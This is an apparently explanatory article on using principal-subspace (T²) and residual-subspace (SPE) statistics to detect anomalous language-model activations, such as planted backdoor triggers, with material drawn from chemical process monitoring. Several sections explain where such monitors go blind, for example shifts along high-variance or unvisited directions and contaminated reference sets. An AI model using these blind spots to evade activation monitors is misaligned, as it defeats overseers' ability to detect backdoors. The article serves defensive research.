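# Principal-subspace and residual-subspace statistics for detecting anomalies in language models

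## Two statistics from one principal component analysis

Anomaly detection is the task of judging whether a new observation belongs with a set of earlier ones accepted as normal. In a language model, the observation can be the model's internal state while it processes a piece of text. An operator records these states on ordinary traffic and wants an alarm when a new one does not belong. The text may be of a kind the model rarely processes, contain a trigger that an attacker planted during training, or lead the model to output a password it should not repeat. Operators have plenty of normal examples but usually few or no anomalous ones, so the detector has to learn from normal examples alone.

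Statisticians worked on detecting anomalies in factories and weapons tests long before there were language models. Their main tool, principal component analysis (PCA), goes back to Karl Pearson in 1901 and Harold Hotelling in the 1930s. It finds the directions in which a data set varies most, so that any new point can be split into a part along those directions and a remainder. Hotelling's T² measures how extreme the first part is relative to normal data, and squared prediction error (SPE, often written Q) measures the size of the remainder. These two statistics remain a standard starting point. For example, *Quantum Spectral Anomaly Detection* (Yuan, Minervini and colleagues, 2026) adapts both to build a detector for quantum states.

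### Activations and their coordinates

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes an activation, which is a vector of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. d is often several thousand. The reference set is the N activations that the detector treats as normal.

Most current language models are transformers, and researchers often take a transformer's activations from its residual stream, the running vector that each layer takes as input and adds to. This use of "residual" is unrelated to the residual subspace of PCA. PCA splits an activation from the residual stream into a principal part and a residual part, as it does any other vector.

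Yuan and colleagues set out the standard steps. The analyst averages the reference activations and subtracts that mean from each of them. Next comes the covariance matrix, a d-by-d table whose entry in row i and column j records how strongly the i-th and j-th numbers vary together. Its eigenvectors u₁, …, u_d are directions at right angles to each other along which the reference data are uncorrelated, and the eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance of the reference data along uᵢ. By convention λ₁ is the largest and the rest follow in falling order. A new activation x then has one coordinate on each eigenvector:

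yᵢ = uᵢ · (x − mean)

The first k eigenvectors span the principal subspace, where the reference set varies most. The other d − k span the residual subspace, where it varies little.

PCA is sensitive to the units of its variables. In *Principal component analysis*, a tutorial for chemists, Bro and Smilde (2014) analyse measurements of 44 red wines in which carbon dioxide readings are in the hundreds and methanol readings are fractions of one. The variables with large values would dominate the analysis, so they first divide each variable by its standard deviation. The entries of an activation have no physical unit, but a few entries with far larger variance than the rest would dominate the leading eigenvectors in the same way. Whether to rescale the entries is therefore a choice that affects both statistics.

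The make-up of the reference set also matters. In *A Generalized T Test and Measure of Multivariate Dispersion*, Hotelling judged newly dropped test bombs against an "old sample" from an initial period. He advised removing any bombs known to be defective from that sample and making sure the crew had dropped the others in the same standard way as the new ones. The same advice applies directly to language models. Capezza, Centofanti and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Multivariate Functional Control Chart* that anomalies in the reference data inflate the alarm thresholds and so weaken later detection.

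### T², SPE and the Mahalanobis distance

With the coordinates in hand, the definitions take one line each:

T² = y₁²/λ₁ + … + yₖ²/λₖ

SPE = yₖ₊₁² + … + y_d²

T² divides each squared coordinate by the reference set's variance in that direction and sums the results. A deviation of 10 adds 1 to the total if the standard deviation in that direction is 10, and 25 if it is 2. SPE sums squared deviations without this weighting.

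The name "squared prediction error" comes from another way to compute the same number. Rebuilding the activation x from only its first k coordinates gives x̂ = mean + y₁u₁ + … + yₖuₖ, and SPE is the squared length of x − x̂. SPE is therefore a reconstruction error, the gap between a data point and its reproduction by a model (here PCA) fitted to normal data. If a neural network trained to compress and rebuild activations replaces PCA, the gap is still a reconstruction error, but it is no longer SPE in the strict sense.

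Hotelling's own statistic had no k in it. Hotelling (1931), in *The Generalization of Student's Ratio*, extended the t-test from one variable to several at once, and the resulting T² used the inverse of the whole covariance matrix. For a single new point, that is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean. SAS's *The MVPMODEL Procedure*, the manual page for a statistics package, gives the short algebra that connects it to PCA. Writing the covariance matrix in terms of its eigenvectors turns the inverse into a plain division by eigenvalues, so the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of yᵢ²/λᵢ over all d directions. Cut that sum at k and the first piece is the modern T². The second piece is a weighted residual score:

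squared Mahalanobis distance = T² + (yₖ₊₁²/λₖ₊₁ + … + y_d²/λ_d)

SPE does not appear in this identity. It covers the same directions as the weighted residual score but leaves out the division.

| Quantity | Directions | Treatment of each squared coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| T² | first k | divided by its variance |
| SPE | remaining d − k | added as it stands |
| Weighted residual score | remaining d − k | divided by its variance |
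| Squared Mahalanobis distance | all d | divided by its variance |

SPE and the weighted residual score can differ greatly. Suppose one residual direction has variance 0.1 and another has variance 0.001. A deviation of 0.2 along the second direction adds only 0.04 to SPE, less than the 0.1 that the first direction contributes on average in normal data, but it adds 40 to the weighted residual score.

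A statistic's name does not always make clear which quantity someone has computed. *Multivariate SPC Charts for Monitoring Batch Processes* (Nomikos and MacGregor, 1995), one of the papers that brought the two statistics into chemical engineering, accurately describes its T² as a Mahalanobis distance in the reduced space. But a reader who overlooks the word "reduced" will think T² sums over every direction.

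Hotelling had a good argument for dividing by variance everywhere. Bombs missed the target by more to the sides than along the line of flight, so normal drops formed an ellipse. If an ellipse of constant density and a circle around the target each hold 99 percent of normal bombs, the ellipse has the smaller area, because normal bombs fall more densely at every point inside it than at any point outside. If faulty bombs scatter widely and more or less evenly, fewer will land in the ellipse and pass as normal. Hotelling claimed this advantage against a wide class of faults but not all of them. Someone who knows how a particular fault behaves may be able to draw a better region.

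SPE measures the residual subspace with a circle, which seems like a step back by that reasoning, but it avoids dividing by small eigenvalues, which are hard to estimate. The bomb example has only two coordinates, but with hundreds or thousands of strongly correlated variables, the covariance matrix is close to singular. Some eigenvalues are then almost zero, and dividing by them magnifies any error in the estimates. If the reference set has no more activations than each activation has entries, some eigenvalues are exactly zero and the Mahalanobis distance is undefined. SPE avoids both problems. A compromise is to add a small constant to each denominator, as Yuan and colleagues do for T² when retained eigenvalues are small or poorly estimated.

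### Two correlated sensors

For example, two thermometers in the same tank might give readings with a correlation of 0.9. If both readings are scaled to mean 0 and variance 1 and plotted against each other, normal readings form a narrow ellipse along the diagonal where the two agree. The first eigenvector points along the ellipse, with variance 1.9, and the second points across it, with variance 0.1. With k = 1, the long axis is the principal subspace and the short axis is the residual subspace.

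When both thermometers read 3, they agree perfectly, so the point lies on the long axis and SPE is 0. But the point is far out along that axis, and T² is 18/1.9, or about 9.5. If the readings are Gaussian, T² exceeds 6.6 for only 1% of normal points, so T² raises an alarm here and SPE does not.

At another moment one thermometer reads 1 and the other −1. Each reading is only one standard deviation from its mean, but it is unusual for the two to disagree this much. The point lies on the short axis, so T² is 0 and SPE is 2, above its one-in-a-hundred threshold of about 0.66. This time only SPE raises an alarm, although the point is less than half as far from the centre as the previous one.

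The full Mahalanobis distance covers both axes. Its square is 9.5 for the first point and 20 for the second, so both exceed its threshold of 9.2, the first only just. This threshold is higher than the 6.6 for T² because a sum over more directions varies more by chance. That extra variation matters for detection power when there are thousands of directions.

### Control limits

The thresholds in the sensor example are control limits: values that normal data exceed at some chosen rate α, such as 1 percent. For T² the theory is old and exact, provided the data are Gaussian. Nomikos and MacGregor give the limit for a new point, where F is the upper α point of the F distribution with k and N − k degrees of freedom:

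T² limit = F · k(N² − 1) / (N(N − k))

When N is large compared with k, this limit approaches the upper α point of the chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom, which is simpler to look up. In small samples, however, the chi-squared limit is too low and would give too many false alarms. With 36 reference points and k = 3, the 1 percent limit is about 14.5 by the F formula and 11.3 by chi-squared. Points in the reference set need a different limit, based on the beta distribution, because they were used to estimate the covariance matrix.

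SPE is harder. For Gaussian data it is a sum of squared normal variables, each with its own variance, and such a sum has no simple closed-form distribution. Jackson and Mudholkar derived an approximate limit in 1979, on the assumption that the covariance matrix is known. It uses three sums over the residual eigenvalues: θ₁ adds up the eigenvalues, θ₂ their squares and θ₃ their cubes. With h₀ = 1 − 2θ₁θ₃/(3θ₂²), and c the upper α point of the standard normal distribution (2.33 for 1 percent), the limit is

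SPE limit = θ₁ · [1 + c√(2θ₂h₀²)/θ₁ + θ₂h₀(h₀ − 1)/θ₁²]^(1/h₀)

The factor θ₁ in front of the bracket is the average SPE of normal data, so the bracket gives the limit as a multiple of that average. For the two thermometers, the formula gives a limit of 0.659, while the exact value is 0.663.

An older approximation by the statistician George Box treats SPE as a chi-squared variable with h degrees of freedom, multiplied by a weight g. The eigenvalues give g = θ₂/θ₁ and h = θ₁²/θ₂. Nomikos and MacGregor estimated g and h more quickly by matching the mean m and variance v of SPE in their reference data, which gives g = v/(2m) and h = 2m²/v. They describe the two approximations as very close. Yu and Sun (2012), in *Partial Sliced Inverse Regression for Quality-Relevant Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring*, recommend Box's, arguing that the two agree only when θ₂² is near θ₁θ₃, which they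 consider uncommon. The condition holds exactly when all residual eigenvalues are equal.

For language models, the choice between these formulas probably matters less than the Gaussian assumption behind both. With 3,000 residual directions of equal variance, random variations in so many terms nearly cancel, so the 1 percent limit is only about 6 percent above the average SPE. If the residual part of normal activations grew 3 percent longer, for example because users began writing in a slightly different style, about half of all normal traffic would exceed the limit.

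The usual remedy is to estimate the limits from data. One fits the PCA on part of the reference set, computes both statistics on held-out normal points, and takes the 99th percentile of each statistic as its 1 percent limit. Capezza and colleagues split 4,000 simulated observations, using 1,000 to fit the model and 3,000 to set the limits. Holding points out matters because PCA picks the directions that best fit its training points, which makes the residuals of those points too small. Activations from tokens in the same document resemble each other, so all tokens from a document should go on the same side of the split. For the same reason, a million tokens from a thousand documents provide much less information about rare values than a million independent points would.

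An empirical limit on T² fixes the rate of false alarms, but the region it accepts is still an ellipsoid centred on the overall mean. Bro and Smilde show the problem with obsidian samples from four quarries, whose trace elements form four separate clusters. A sample in the empty middle is far from nearly every other sample, yet its T² is unremarkable because it lies near the overall mean. Activations from a model that handles prose, program code and several languages may well cluster too, and no threshold on T² would find a point in the gap between clusters. Bro and Smilde suggest using the distance to the nearest reference point for such data, which would detect that point.

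Running two alarms also produces more false alarms than running one. Capezza and colleagues correct for this by giving each statistic a false-alarm rate of 1 − √(1 − α), where α is the desired overall rate. For an overall rate of 5 percent, each gets about 2.5 percent. The correction is exact if the two statistics are independent. Yu and Sun instead use a combined index, dividing each statistic by its own limit and adding the results.

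### The choice of k

T² and SPE both depend on k. Raising k by one removes yₖ₊₁² from SPE and adds yₖ₊₁²/λₖ₊₁ to T², but doesn't change the full Mahalanobis distance. A small change in k can therefore move an anomaly that lies mostly along one eigenvector from one statistic to the other.

The most common rule chooses the smallest k for which the first k eigenvalues add up to a set share of the total variance, usually 70 to 90 percent according to Capezza and colleagues. The scree test plots the eigenvalues in descending order and keeps the components before the curve flattens. For variables scaled to unit variance, a rule of thumb is to keep components with eigenvalues above 1, because each explains more variance than a single variable does. The broken-stick rule compares each component's share of the variance with the expected length of the corresponding piece of a unit-length stick broken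 at random, and keeps components until one's share is no larger than that length. Cross-validation hides part of the data, predicts it from the rest with different values of k, and stops adding components when they no longer improve the prediction.

These rules seldom give the same number of components. In Nomikos and MacGregor's data from 36 normal runs of a polymer reactor, the first four components explain 38.6, 11.7, 6.5 and 4.6 percent of the variation. The corresponding broken-stick values are 11.6, 8.8, 7.4 and 6.5, so the broken-stick rule keeps two components. One form of cross-validation gave three and another gave two or three. Nomikos and MacGregor chose three, which together explain about 57 percent of the variation. A rule requiring 70 percent would have kept more, but they accepted the lower figure because they attributed most of the remaining variation to measurement noise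 and random differences between runs.

A hard cut is also fragile when λₖ and λₖ₊₁ are nearly equal, because a slightly different reference set could swap the two directions. Yuan and colleagues replace the hard cut with a gradual one, so directions near the border count partly as principal and partly as residual.

All these criteria measure how well k components describe normal data, but a k that does this well may not be the best for detecting anomalies. Bro and Smilde make the same point about classification, where cross-validation may select five components even though the seventh would help separate the classes. They advise choosing the number of components to suit the goal. A researcher with some known anomalies can choose the k that detects them best, but has to report results on different anomalies, because the score on the first set would overstate the method's performance.

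### Comparing detectors

Most experiments on neural networks report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) instead of a control limit. The AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen anomaly a higher score than a randomly chosen normal case. If two anomalies score 3 and 9 and three normal cases score 1, 2 and 4, the anomaly has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUROC depends only on the order of scores, it can be used to compare T² and SPE without rescaling them or choosing a threshold.

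AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that no operator would accept. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can miss most anomalies when its threshold allows only one false alarm per thousand normal inputs, and a busy service may need an even lower rate.

An AUROC well below 0.5 means that anomalies tend to score lower than normal data, for instance because they bunch near the mean and so have an unusually small T². An alarm triggered only by high values will miss them. SAS's *The MVPMONITOR Procedure* sets a lower limit on SPE as well as an upper one, so an unusually small residual also triggers an alarm.

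## Which shifts each statistic detects, and why

The simplest model of an anomaly is a normal activation with a fixed vector δ added to it. If normal activations are Gaussian and the detector has their exact mean and covariance, we can calculate how often each statistic raises an alarm. Real anomalies are less regular, but this model explains most of the differences between T², SPE and the Mahalanobis distance.

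### The effect of a shift

The shift δ has a coordinate on each eigenvector, sᵢ = uᵢ · δ, so it moves each coordinate of the activation from yᵢ to yᵢ + sᵢ. The square of the new coordinate is yᵢ² + 2yᵢsᵢ + sᵢ². The middle term averages to zero over normal data, which leaves these average gains:

gain in T² = s₁²/λ₁ + … + sₖ²/λₖ

gain in SPE = sₖ₊₁² + … + s_d²

The part of the shift δ in the residual subspace does not change T², however large it is, and the part in the principal subspace does not change SPE. Every shift raises the squared Mahalanobis distance on average, because that distance includes a contribution of sᵢ²/λᵢ from each of the d directions.

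How easily a gain can be detected depends on its size relative to the statistic's ordinary variation. On normal data, T² has mean k and standard deviation √(2k), and the squared Mahalanobis distance has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). SPE has mean θ₁ and standard deviation √(2θ₂), where θ₁ is the sum of the residual eigenvalues and θ₂ is the sum of their squares. When a statistic sums over many directions, its 1 percent limit is about 2.5 standard deviations above its mean, so a shift with a gain of that size triggers an alarm about half the time.

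For shifts in random directions, these formulas seem to favour SPE. On average, only k/d of such a shift's squared length lies in the principal subspace. With 4,000 dimensions and k = 100, that is 2.5 percent, and T² then divides it by the largest variances in the data. Yuan and colleagues call SPE the usual default and recommend T² for anomalies that stay inside the principal subspace but reach unusually far along one of its lower-variance directions. But anomalies need not point in random directions. Strange text passes through the same weights as ordinary text, so its activations may differ mostly along directions that already vary a lot.

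Anomalies can also have a different spread from normal data. If vᵢ is the anomalies' variance along uᵢ, the average gain in T² becomes the sum of (sᵢ² + vᵢ − λᵢ)/λᵢ over the first k directions, which can be negative. Suppose k = 10 and the anomalies are all of one narrow kind, with half the normal variance in every principal direction. Even if their mean is two standard deviations from the normal mean along one of these directions, their average T² is 5 + 4 = 9, below the normal average of 10.

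The denominators come from the reference set, so anomalies in that set raise λᵢ along their own shift, which partly masks them. In *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), a detector flagged memos with an AUROC of 0.326 when its reference set included memos and 0.911 when it didn't.

### How large a shift guarantees an alarm

Chemical engineers, who call anomalies faults, worked out how large a fault must be before a statistic is certain to detect it. *Subspace Approach to Multidimensional Fault Identification and Reconstruction* (Dunia and Qin, 1998) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for detection by SPE, based on the size of the fault and the directions in which it can move the data. A companion paper, *A unified geometric approach* (1998), covers faults along a single known direction. *Reconstruction-based fault identification using a combined index* (Yue and Qin, 2001) derives detection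 conditions for an index that combines SPE with T².

A general form of the argument appears in Sun and Qin, in *Maximizing Fault Detectability with Closed-Loop Control*. Each statistic is the squared length of a vector made from the data point. For SPE, that vector is the residual part of the point. For T², it is the principal part with each coordinate divided by its standard deviation. Call the control limit L. A normal point that raises no alarm gives a vector of length at most √L, and the shift adds a vector of length g, where g² is the gain defined above. The sum of the two vectors has length at least g − √L, so the alarm must sound if

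g > 2√L

If g is zero, the statistic cannot detect the fault at any size.

For the two thermometers in the previous section, T² has a limit of 6.6 and SPE has a limit of 0.66. A shift along the diagonal, where the readings normally agree, must be longer than 7.1 to guarantee a T² alarm, while a shift perpendicular to the diagonal only has to be longer than 1.6 to guarantee an SPE alarm.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2020) show in *Detection and Detectability of Intermittent Faults* that g > 2√L is necessary as well as sufficient for guaranteed detection when T² is computed over all the variables. If g is no more than 2√L, some normal point within the limit lies exactly opposite the shift and cancels enough of it to prevent an alarm. They also explain that the guarantee assumes the normal part of the observation would have stayed within the limit by itself, as it does 99 percent of the time at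 a 1 percent false alarm rate. Without this assumption, no finite shift is certain to trigger an alarm, because Gaussian data are unbounded.

Reducing normal variation makes the same fault easier to detect. Sun and Qin simulated a controller that adjusts an input to keep an output steady. With k = 1, the output makes up the whole residual subspace, and SPE is its square. The SPE limit is 6.56, so detection is guaranteed only for shifts above 5.12. A shift of 4.56 raised an alarm in 94.3 percent of samples, and in 97.7 percent under a different controller that kept the output as steady as possible. In a second test, they added a bias of 2.05 to the input, which T² monitors, and T² missed nearly half the faulty samples. With the controller switched off, the input no longer fluctuated, and T² detected every faulty sample. An operator of a language model might get a similar benefit from a separate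 reference set for each language or task, if normal activations vary less within each set. However, each set would contain fewer points, making its variances harder to estimate.

Averaging is another way to reduce variation. Zhao and colleagues compute T² on the mean of the last W observations. If the N reference points and the new observations are independent, the limit falls from L to

L · (N + W) / (W(N + 1))

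With a large reference set, the limit is close to L/W, so the smallest shift guaranteed to be detected shrinks by a factor of √W. The limit never falls below L/(N + 1), because the reference mean also has error. A window longer than the fault is counterproductive, because a fault lasting 5 observations shifts an average over 20 by only a quarter of its size. The best window is as long as the fault, but nobody knows that length in advance, so Zhao and colleagues run several windows at once. Averaging over tokens could help in the same way if a shift persists through a passage, but the benefit would be smaller because neighbouring tokens are not independent.

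### An example in 100 dimensions

Suppose activations have 100 dimensions, ten with variance 100 and ninety with variance 1. With k = 10, the ten large-variance directions form the principal subspace. At a 1 percent false alarm rate, the limits are 23.2 for T², 124.1 for SPE and 135.8 for the squared Mahalanobis distance. The table gives the share of shifted points that exceed each limit.

| Shift | T² | SPE | Full Mahalanobis |
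|---|---|---|---|
| 10 along a principal direction | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 50 along a principal direction | 86.5% | 1.0% | 25.7% |
| 10 along a residual direction | 1.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% |

A shift of 10 along a principal direction is only one standard deviation, and no statistic detects it at a rate much above its false alarm rate. If the shift persisted, T² computed on the average of 25 independent observations would detect it 86.5 percent of the time. In the residual subspace, a shift of 10 is ten standard deviations and adds 100 to SPE, which normally varies by about 13. A detector based on plain distance would probably miss this shift, because it is small compared with a normal point's usual distance from the mean, about 33.

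The middle row shows that including irrelevant directions makes a shift harder to detect. A shift of 50 along a principal direction adds 25 to both T² and the squared Mahalanobis distance. But the standard deviation is 4.5 for T² and 14.1 for the squared Mahalanobis distance, because the latter also includes random variation from ninety directions that the shift does not affect. An operator who knew the direction of the shift and tested that coordinate alone would detect it more than 99 percent of the time. For the residual shift in the last row, the Mahalanobis distance includes only ten irrelevant directions, so it detects the shift almost as well as a statistic limited to the residual subspace.

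The shift needed to trigger an alarm grows slowly with the number of directions the detector tests. For a shift along one axis to trigger an alarm half the time, it must be about 2.6 standard deviations long if the detector tests only that axis, 3.8 if it tests 10 directions, 6 if it tests 100, and more than 14 if it tests 4,000.

Using T² and SPE as separate alarms avoids much of the problem. If each has a false alarm rate of about 0.5 percent, the pair has the same overall rate as the Mahalanobis distance. Together they detect the shift of 50 about 81 percent of the time, compared with 25.7 percent for the Mahalanobis distance, and still detect nearly all the residual shifts. The Mahalanobis distance is better for shifts spread over both subspaces. As a rough guide, it does better than T² alone when the residual part of its gain is more than √(d/k) − 1 times the principal part (about 2.2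 times here).

In this example, the guarantee from the previous subsection requires a shift of 22.3, but SPE detects a shift of 10 in 99.9 percent of cases. The guarantee covers the worst case, in which a normal point's entire residual part points directly against the shift. This almost never happens in 90 dimensions, because a random vector is nearly always close to a right angle with any given direction. The conditions are still useful for identifying shifts that a statistic cannot detect at all, but they are a poor guide to the size needed in practice.

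In *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring*, Alcala and Qin measured detection rates in a smaller simulation. Three hidden variables plus noise determined the readings of six sensors, and each of 2,000 faults added a random amount between 0 and 5 to one randomly chosen sensor. SPE detected 78.4 percent of the faults, T² detected 25.7 percent, and the sum of the two, each divided by its own limit, detected 76.5 percent. A fault in a single sensor breaks its usual correlation with the others, which puts part of the shift in the residual subspace, where normal variation is small. Such faults suit SPE, so the result is weak evidence about anomalies that preserve the correlations. The combined statistic covers both kinds of anomaly, and in this simulation its detection rate was about two percentage points lower than that of SPE alone.

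In the 100-dimensional example, k = 10 is the obvious choice, but real data rarely have such a clear boundary. In *A Study on the Selection of Model Dimensions*, Tamura and Tsujita varied k for 16 sensors in a simulated chemical plant. SPE was most sensitive to three sensor faults at k = 4, 12 and 13 respectively, and T² at k = 8, 14 and 14. Raising k by one moves an eigenvector from SPE to T². They therefore suggest computing SPE from a PCA model with k components and T² from one with k + 1, so that both statistics include the eigenvector on the boundary. When there are no known faults to guide the choice of k, they recommend monitoring with many PCA models, each with a different k, if there is enough computing power.

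### Uneven variances in the residual subspace

The ninety residual directions in the example all have variance 1, so SPE and the weighted residual score are identical. Suppose instead that 45 of them have variance 1.9 and the other 45 have 0.1. The average SPE is still 90, but the high-variance half produces almost all of it. SPE therefore behaves like a sum over about 50 equal directions instead of 90, and its limit rises to about 137.

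A shift of 3 along one of the low-variance directions is more than nine standard deviations. It adds only 9 to SPE, which has a standard deviation of 18, so SPE detects it 2.7 percent of the time. The shift adds 9/0.1 = 90 to the weighted residual score, which detects it 99.6 percent of the time.

Weighting can make detection worse, even with exact variances. For a shift of 10 along one of the high-variance directions, SPE detects more than 95 percent of cases and the weighted score about 82 percent. Weighting divides the gain from this shift by 1.9 and makes the low-variance directions contribute as much random variation as the others. For small shifts, weighting helps if the variance along the shift is below the root mean square of the residual variances, about 1.35 here, and hurts if it is above.

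Hotelling argued for dividing by variance on the assumption that faults scatter roughly evenly across directions. Such faults stand out most in the directions where normal data vary least. If anomalies follow the directions in which normal data already vary, dividing by variance hides them. *Decodable but Not Detectable* calls a version of this a "whitening pathology" (whitening means rescaling the data so that every direction has variance 1). Which case applies to a neural network depends on where its anomalies lie and on how uneven its residual variances are, which researchers have measured in vision models.

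### Estimating small variances

In practice, the detector has to estimate the covariance matrix from the reference set, whereas so far we have assumed it has the exact matrix. For 4,000-dimensional activations, the matrix has about eight million distinct entries to estimate. The Mahalanobis distance and the weighted residual score both depend heavily on the matrix's smallest eigenvalues.

Estimated eigenvalues are more spread out than the true ones. If 100 directions all have variance 1 and the reference set has 400 points, the Marchenko–Pastur law puts the estimates between about 0.25 and 2.25. An uneven residual spectrum may therefore be an artefact of a small sample. Along a direction with an estimate of 0.25, new normal points still have variance 1, so that direction adds 4 on average to each point's weighted score instead of 1.

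These errors add up in the full Mahalanobis distance. With 100 dimensions and 200 reference points, the squared distance averages about 100 for the reference points themselves and about 204 for new normal points, so the chi-squared limit of 135.8 would flag about 97 percent of normal traffic. The F-based limit corrects the false alarm rate but reduces detection. With a known covariance matrix, the Mahalanobis distance detects the shift of 10 in the residual subspace 99.8 percent of the time. Under the distribution that Zhao and colleagues give for T² on shifted data, that rate falls to 88 percent with 200 reference points and to about 11 percent with 110. SPE would lose much less, because it does not divide by the small variances and 110 points are enough to locate ten directions with variances this large.

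The same problem occurs when testing whether two groups have the same mean. In 1996 Bai and Saranadasa showed that Hotelling's test loses power as the number of dimensions approaches the number of samples. *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing under Mean-difference Alternatives* (2014) attributes this to the difficulty of estimating the many entries of the inverse covariance matrix from few samples. Bai and Saranadasa dropped the inverse and used the squared distance between the two group means, minus a correction for chance. *A review of 20 years of naive tests of significance* (2016) notes that such an unweighted test can be more powerful than Hotelling's even when there are enough samples to compute Hotelling's. Dividing by the covariance helps in a few dimensions but "becomes a liability" in many, according to *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data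 with applications to gene-set testing* (2010). SPE makes the same trade-off for a single new observation, but only in the residual subspace.

SPE still needs a control limit, and the usual formulas calculate it from the same small eigenvalues. Tamura and Tsujita tested their models on 10,000 new normal points with limits designed for a 5 percent false alarm rate. For several models with many components, the actual rate was about 40 percent. They had to raise those limits by a factor of two or three to bring false alarms below 5 percent. Setting the limits from held-out data would have revealed the problem before deployment.

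### Directions the reference set never visits

A reference set of 1,000 activations, centered on its mean, spans at most 999 dimensions. In a 4,000-dimensional space, it has no variance along at least 3,001 orthogonal directions, so the ordinary Mahalanobis distance is undefined.

Software often uses a pseudoinverse instead, which inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and gives the remaining directions zero weight. An activation could then move any distance along those 3,001 directions without changing its score. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026), which concerns requests outside the range an assistant handles, suggests the pseudoinverse as one reason Mahalanobis detection performs worse with few training examples.

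*ReMaD* (2026) scores only the k directions with the most variance, to avoid magnifying noise in directions with small eigenvalues. Like T², this score is a good choice if the anomalies lie in the leading directions, but it misses every shift confined to the directions it drops.

Shrinkage keeps every direction. It mixes the estimated covariance matrix S with a multiple of the identity matrix I:

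shrunk covariance = (1 − α)S + α · m · I

Here m is the average eigenvalue, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the mixing, not the α used in the control limits. The eigenvectors stay the same, and each eigenvalue λᵢ becomes (1 − α)λᵢ + αm, which is above zero even if λᵢ is zero. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance, because mixing in the identity matrix makes the estimate more stable but biases it, whereas S alone is right on average. In 2004, Ledoit and Wolf derived a formula that estimates from the data the α that minimises the expected squared error of the whole matrix.

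Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage minimizes the expected squared error of the whole covariance matrix, which is not quite the right target for anomaly detection. That error depends mostly on the large eigenvalues, while the Mahalanobis distance is most sensitive to the small ones. In the example with an uneven residual subspace, the average eigenvalue is 10.9 because ten of the hundred directions have variance 100. With about 130 reference points, the Ledoit–Wolf formula would choose α near 0.1, which raises a variance of 0.1 to 1.18, nearly twelve times too high. Even if the estimates were perfect before shrinkage, the shift of 3 that added 90 to the weighted residual score would now add less than 8, and its detection rate would fall from 99.6 percent to about 9 percent.

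A better target in this case is the average of the residual eigenvalues alone, which is 1. With the same α of 0.1, shrinkage then raises the variance of 0.1 to 0.19, and the detection rate is about 90 percent. Neither target helps much with a shift along a principal direction. Ordinary Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage lowers a variance of 100 only to 91, so a shift of 10 adds 1.1 instead of 1. *Decodable but Not Detectable* likewise finds that shrinkage provides limited improvement when the useful signal lies in high-variance directions.

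The methods treat an unvisited direction very differently:

| Method | Weight on a squared deviation in an unvisited direction |
|---|---|
| Pseudoinverse | 0 |
| T² or *ReMaD* | 0 |
| SPE | 1 |
| Shrinkage | 1/(αm) |

The right weight for a direction in which the reference set has no variation depends on why it has none. The sample may be too small to show variation that normal activations do have. New normal activations will then soon vary along that direction, and a large weight would cause false alarms. Or the network may never produce variation in that direction on normal inputs, for instance because two entries of the activation always rise and fall together. Then even a tiny deviation is strong evidence of an anomaly, and the weight should be very large.

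Distinguishing these cases requires held-out normal data, because the variance estimated from the reference set is zero in both. If v is the average variance of held-out points across the residual directions, T² + SPE/v covers the whole space without dividing by small individual eigenvalues. It gives every residual direction the same weight, so it can miss a small shift along a direction in which normal data varies unusually little. The operator can weight the residual directions separately only with enough normal data to measure the variance along each one.

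## Faults in chemical plants

Chemical engineers began using T² and SPE together in the early 1990s. By then, process computers were recording hundreds of temperatures, pressures and flow rates, often every second, but most plants still charted only a few product properties, one at a time. *Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes* (MacGregor and Kourti, 1995) shows how such charts can mislead. In its example, a customer complains about a batch of product whose two quality measurements are each within their limits. Only the combination of the two values is unusual, as with the thermometers in the first section.

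A Mahalanobis distance over all the variables would flag the bad lot, but MacGregor and Kourti advise against using it with many correlated variables, because it can raise an alarm over a small, mostly random deviation that has almost no effect on the product. They instead compute T² from the first few components. This chart covers only the kinds of variation present in the reference data, so they add an SPE chart to detect new kinds of event.

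Part of this argument is that a small deviation in a low-variance direction rarely spoils a batch of polymer. Someone looking for tampering in a language model can't assume that such a deviation is usually harmless.

### What each alarm means to an engineer

A high SPE means that the usual correlations between sensor readings no longer hold, so the PCA model no longer describes the plant. A high T² with a normal SPE means that the readings are still correlated as usual but are unusually far from their averages. For example, if an operator raises the production rate, feed flows, cooling and pressures may all rise in roughly their normal proportions, and T² can exceed its limit even though nothing is wrong.

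Operating conditions in a plant often change. MacGregor and Kourti describe 350 hours of records from a mineral processing plant, which formed three separate clusters when plotted on the leading components. Each cluster corresponded to different operating conditions, and one of them combined low copper in the feed with low lead recovery. If the reference set had covered only one cluster, a move to another could have raised an alarm. After a T² alarm, engineers should therefore first check whether someone changed the settings or the raw material, whereas an SPE alarm points more towards faulty equipment.

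Real faults often raise both statistics. MacGregor and Kourti simulated a polyethylene reactor in which deposits gradually built up in the second section, and T² and SPE both exceeded their limits soon after the fouling began. They used partial least squares, a relative of PCA that chooses directions that also predict product quality. To find the cause, they split SPE into the contributions of individual sensors. The largest came from the temperatures of the mixture leaving the second section and the coolant entering its jacket. Together these suggested poor heat transfer, and therefore fouling.

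### The Tennessee Eastman process

The standard test for these methods is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant that Downs and Vogel of the Eastman Chemical company published in 1993. Eastman based it on a real process but altered the chemistry and operating conditions to protect trade secrets, according to *Process monitoring using causal map and multivariate statistics* (Chiang and Braatz, 2002). Gases A, C, D and E react to form two liquid products, G and H, and an unwanted by-product, F. The feed also contains an inert gas, B. The plant has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, and control loops adjust the valves to hold it steady.

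The simulator includes 21 faults. Some are sudden steps in a temperature or feed composition, and others are random fluctuations, sticking valves or a slow drift in the reaction rate. The simulator's creators kept the causes of faults 16 to 20 secret. Each test run lasts 48 hours, with readings of 52 variables every three minutes. The fault begins after eight hours, so each run has 160 normal samples followed by 800 faulty ones.

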